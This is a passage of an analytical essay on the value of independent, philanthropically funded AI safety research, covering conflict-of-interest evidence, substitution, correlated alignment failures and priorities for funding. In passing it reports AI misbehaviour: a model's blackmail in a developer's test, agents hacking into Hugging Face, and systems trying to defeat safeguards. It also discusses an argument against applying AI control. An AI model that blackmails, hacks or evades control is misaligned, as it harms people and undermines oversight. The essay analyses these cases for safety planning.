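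Two later experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read one summary of a real company-funded trial and rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10. Doctors who saw the company's name were 0.2 points more confident than doctors who saw no funding statement. Those who also saw the authors' ties to the company were 0.4 points less confident. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the study was only big enough to detect a large effect.

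*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and a made-up trial. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without. Yet they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results.

The experiments' results may differ because of what the doctors knew. According to the NEJM post, Kesselheim's doctors had learned in advance that the experiment was about funding. The French and Dutch doctors hadn't, and each read only one summary, so they couldn't compare funders. People may discount company-funded research only when something draws their attention to the funding. In a public argument over whether a model is safe, the developer's critics will point out who funded the research. So independent funding probably matters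 more for a disputed safety report than for an ordinary technical paper.

In 2025 Gallup found that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should run safety tests before AI systems are released, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. But Gallup was asking who should do the testing, so some of the same people might be happy with independent experts paid by a developer.

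### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose 80% of AI systems of a certain kind are safe. An independent tester passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. A tester with a conflict of interest passes 99% of the safe systems and 60% of the unsafe ones. An alarmist tester passes 80% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI evaluators. The table applies them to 1,000 systems.

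| | Independent tester | Conflicted tester | Alarmist tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 760 | 792 | 640 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Safe systems that fail | 40 | 8 | 160 |
| Unsafe systems that fail | 160 | 80 | 180 |
| Chance that a system is safe if it passes | 95% | 87% | 97% |
| Chance that a system is unsafe if it fails | 80% | 91% | 53% |

A pass from the independent tester raises confidence that a system is safe from 80% to 95%. A pass from the conflicted tester raises it only to 87%, because 120 of the 912 systems it passes are unsafe. Anyone who mistook the conflicted tester for an independent one would think a system that passed had a 5% chance of being unsafe, when the real chance was 13%.

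A fail is more convincing from the conflicted tester than from the independent one. A lenient tester rarely fails a safe system, so its fail implies a 91% chance that the system is dangerous, compared with 80% for the independent tester. People tend to believe admissions against the speaker's interest for the same reason. Anthropic's blackmail figure for its own model, for example, was more convincing than it would have been from a rival. This reasoning works only if the finding is unwelcome to whoever reports it, so it would be weaker if alarming findings turned out to be good advertising.

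Real readers may not reason this way. Tijdink and colleagues found that psychiatrists rated negative results 0.8 points out of 10 more credible than positive ones, but negative results got no detectable extra credibility when a company had paid for the trial.

The conflicted tester is still much worse overall. Replacing it with the independent one would catch 80 more unsafe systems but hold back 32 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile unless holding back a safe system does at least two and a half times as much harm as releasing an unsafe one.

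A conflict of interest makes a test result less convincing even if the tester is honest. Suppose a developer's auditor applies the same standards as the independent tester, but readers can't see this and think there is a 50% chance that the auditor is lenient. After a pass, they should put the chance that the system is safe at about 91%. If the same test had been independently funded, they could have put it at 95%.

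Donors have interests and opinions too, so an evaluator that is independent of developers isn't necessarily neutral. If its donors were convinced that AI is dangerous, it might behave like the alarmist tester. A pass from it would then be very reassuring, but a fail would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

METR says its independent funding helps keep its research accurate. This is plausible, but METR has an obvious interest in the claim. Researchers could test it by planting known faults in some models, leaving others alone and sending both kinds to evaluators with different funding. The evaluators' pass rates could then replace the invented ones in the table. The hard part would be hiding the test from the evaluators, because a lenient one might become strict if it guessed.

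### Work that developers would have paid for anyway

A donor can waste money on excellent research if a developer would otherwise have paid for it, a problem known as substitution. Suppose a donor could fund either a tool for monitoring AI agents or a study of whether developers keep their safety promises. If there is an 80% chance that a developer would otherwise fund the tool, the donor adds, on average, only a fifth of its value. If that chance is only 10% for the study, the donor adds nine-tenths of the study's value. The study would therefore be the better choice even if it were only a quarter as valuable as the tool.

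This assumes that the developer's version would be as good as the donor's. If people trusted a developer-funded audit less, it might be worth only 60% as much as an independent one. An 80% chance of getting it would then be worth 48% of an independent audit, so a donor who paid for the independent audit would add the other 52%, rather than a fifth.

A donor can also fund work sooner than a developer would have. A two-year head start could be very valuable when models change every few months.

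*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay, argues that donors should take substitution more seriously. In its simplified model, safety work earns an AI company money by protecting its brand and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. The company keeps spending on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. If a donor pays for some of the commercially useful safety work, the company can do less of it, and the total hardly changes. The company may also spend the savings on building more powerful models faster, though the author thinks this effect is small.

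The author doesn't think donors have lost much this way so far, because companies used to have little commercial reason to work on the most serious risks. That changed when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. The author now advises donors to be wary of research that a company might well produce within a couple of months.

This advice seems right for work that plainly improves a product, such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. It is less convincing for research whose value isn't obvious yet. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its grants helped Redwood Research pioneer ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to defeat the safeguards, and institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute have since taken up this work. If developers now fund such research too, that may be because a donor's early grant showed it was worth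 doing. A donor who looked only at what developers fund now would wrongly conclude that the early grant had been unnecessary.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities very well, as the mixed success of Delaney and colleagues' forecast shows.

### Whether donors should let warning signs happen

The essay also makes a more contested claim, that preventing AI incidents may achieve little in the long run. It compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, awareness fades, and the effort falls again. A donor who prevents incidents may therefore only be replacing effort that others would have made in response to them.

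The author then suggests that preventing incidents could even be slightly harmful. Once AI systems can take over from people, a safety failure might lead to a takeover instead of a warning. If safety is likely to be inadequate by then, the best hope may be a frightening but contained incident beforehand that persuades governments to agree to a treaty. The author therefore leans against developers applying "AI control" (techniques that restrain systems which may be trying to misbehave) yet. The author thinks donors should instead fund policy advocacy, methods for checking that countries obey a treaty, or ambitious research that may pay off only later, because none of these makes warning signs much less likely.

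There is some evidence that incidents get politicians' attention. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after the attack on Hugging Face, and that Lieu gave the attack as an example of the problem the bill addressed. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, let alone agreeing a treaty.

In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI criticizes the hope that an AI disaster will serve as a useful warning. Elmore finds this hope callous and expects most disasters to cause confusion. In one imagined example, an AI system kills intensive care patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. Elmore argues that people treat an event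 as a warning only if someone has already taught them what it would mean. A commenter replied that political scientists have some evidence that shocks make new policies possible, but agreed that using such moments takes a lot of preparation.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* is also pessimistic, although it supports an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI. It lists conditions that an incident would have to meet, including that it happens early enough, that it is sudden and shocking, that people blame AI for it, and that they respond by restraining AI. A pandemic started with AI's help could easily fail the last two. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and governments might respond to a new pandemic by using more AI to prepare for the next one. COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little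 to prevent a repeat.

The plan also depends on knowing when AI systems will be able to take over. The thermostat essay says its author doesn't know when that will be, and that it could be soon. If donors and developers guessed wrong, they would have held back the safeguards just when people needed them. Even the incidents that were contained would have victims.

Donors could get much of the benefit without allowing any harm by paying for independent investigations of incidents that happen anyway. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave the public more to learn from without anyone having to allow a second attack. Independent money suits this work because developers have good reasons to keep incidents quiet. Donors can also reject the claim about warning signs and still worry about substitution, since a developer's willingness to pay for a project doesn't depend on whether disasters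 are useful.

### Approaches that do not fail together

No alignment method is certain to work, so safety researchers increasingly recommend using several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven techniques, seven ways they can fail, and how much those failures overlap. The overlap matters because using several techniques would be no safer than using one if they all failed in the same circumstances.

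For example, suppose a developer uses three methods, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, all three methods will fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose all three assume that models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use, and fail if that is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, which accounts for half of each method's risk, they will fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often.

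A fourth method that relied on the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk, but one that didn't would cut it to about 2.5%, even if it failed half the time. So a mediocre idea from an outsider could be more useful than another excellent one from the developer's laboratory.

When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it made a version of this argument by calling for "uncorrelated" work outside the companies. It also wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". A lab has a comparative advantage in a kind of research if it gives up less other work to do it than outsiders would. OpenAI's mathematicians might be better than a university's at alignment theory but still do more good by working on models that nobody outside OpenAI can use.

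The statement is fairly credible because a developer has little to gain from admitting that others are better placed to do some alignment research. But OpenAI was paying for that research, so the statement is stronger evidence for the value of independent researchers than for the value of independent money.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund makes the case for independent money itself. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which it wrote soon after the AI Safety Fund began in 2023, gives four reasons:

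- Companies have an incentive to prefer safety work that helps them financially, and to play down catastrophic risks.
- Researchers outside the companies may feel freer to disagree with them or point out irresponsible behaviour.
- Companies favour methods that suit their strengths, such as research on large models, and neglect others.
- Universities and nonprofits may be better at training newcomers.

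The points about incentives and criticism still seem sound. The other two are weaker now that developers' fellowships train many newcomers and cover robustness to attack, which the fund had listed as largely neglected. The fund's worry about alignment theory has held up better.

Having more donors doesn't guarantee funding for more approaches. Ten donors who all follow the same adviser may support a narrower range of ideas than one developer that lets ten universities choose which projects to fund.

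### The case against paying extra for independence

Developers can argue that donors should leave much of this research to them, because they have the newest models, enormous computing power and many of the best-qualified staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that, less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model with a handful of chips. Companies now build the leading models in private, and safety research is moving to those companies and to nonprofits with more money than universities.

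Independent research can also be less relevant. A developer's employee who finds a fault in a new model can test a repair the same week. An outsider might spend a year studying an older open model, then discover that the result doesn't apply to the new one. If independent researchers produce half as much useful knowledge per dollar, independence would have to double the value of each result to make up the difference. That is quite possible for a safety audit, which is of little use if nobody believes it. It is much less likely for a faster way of searching a model's internal calculations, because anyone with the model can check whether it works.

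Philanthropic money is scarce too. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Donors who tried to match developers' computing power would soon run out of money. This is a good reason for donors to be selective, but not to stay away.

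In October 2025, Coefficient wrote that it could typically offer new donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants that Good Ventures, its main funder, would make with a little more money. Coefficient is an interested party, since it advises more than 20 donors on AI safety and was seeking more. It gave reasons for the figure but no calculation.

Several of the reasons have little to do with independence from developers. Some worthwhile projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, aren't a good fit for Good Ventures. New donors may also correct mistakes by Coefficient, which admits it was slow to expand its funding of technical research. Coefficient adds that AI safety as a whole is underfunded, but that should make Good Ventures' own grants more valuable too, so it can't explain why other donors' grants would be several times better.

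The reason most relevant to independence is that many groups don't want one donor to supply most of their money. Especially in policy work, a group's donors affect who will listen to it, so a group that works on European policy benefits from having European donors. If a group accepts money from Good Ventures only up to the amount that others give, each outside dollar can allow it to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

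This doesn't automatically double the outside donor's impact, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good at this group as in one of Good Ventures' marginal grants. The outside dollar adds two units of good and moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth one unit to a use worth two, for a total gain of three. If the group were no better than the marginal grant, the gain would be only one unit, however much Good Ventures money the donation drew in.

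Coefficient's multiplier compares some philanthropic grants with others, so it doesn't measure how much better independent money is than a developer's. It is stronger evidence that a field with one dominant donor benefits from having more donors.

### Where independence matters most

Independence is most valuable when outsiders can't check the work, when its results could hurt a particular developer, and when no developer would pay for it. The table ranks six kinds of work by these criteria, starting with those where independence matters most. The order is a judgement, and there will be exceptions.

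| Kind of work | Can outsiders check it? | Could it hurt a developer? | Would developers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, safety ratings and investigations of incidents | Often not, because the evidence may be confidential | Yes, usually one in particular | Often, but their payment makes the result less credible |
| Policy research, for example on legal liability or slowing AI development | Only partly, because omissions are hard to see | Yes, often all of them | Rarely, if it might restrict them |
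| Tests for deception or dangerous abilities | Yes, on open models | Yes, if its models do badly | Often |
| Alignment theory and new ways of building AI | Usually, though it may take experts | Only if it makes current methods obsolete | Sometimes |
| Training for new researchers | Yes, by following their careers | Rarely | Often, especially if they hope to hire them |
| Open technical tools | Yes, by using them | Rarely | Often |

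Audits most need funding that the developer doesn't control, because other people have to rely on them without seeing the evidence. But a levy or a central pool could supply that funding as well as a philanthropist could. Donations may therefore be better spent on policy research, since governments that want to attract AI companies may be as reluctant to fund it as the companies are.

Tests for dangerous abilities belong in the middle because other researchers can often repeat them. Independent money still helps when several companies will use the same test. Coefficient paid for a Stanford team to create Cybench, which evaluators now use to measure models' hacking abilities before release. A developer could have paid for it, but rivals might then have suspected that the developer had seen the answers, as happened with OpenAI and FrontierMath.

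In alignment theory, a developer's money could do as much good as a donor's if independent experts chose the research, because the source of funding doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

Independent money matters least for open technical tools. Coefficient also supported Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up with commercial investors. The early grant may have helped it get that far, but private money was evidently available for this kind of work. And if one of its tools finds a mistake in a program, programmers can confirm it themselves without knowing who funded the tool.
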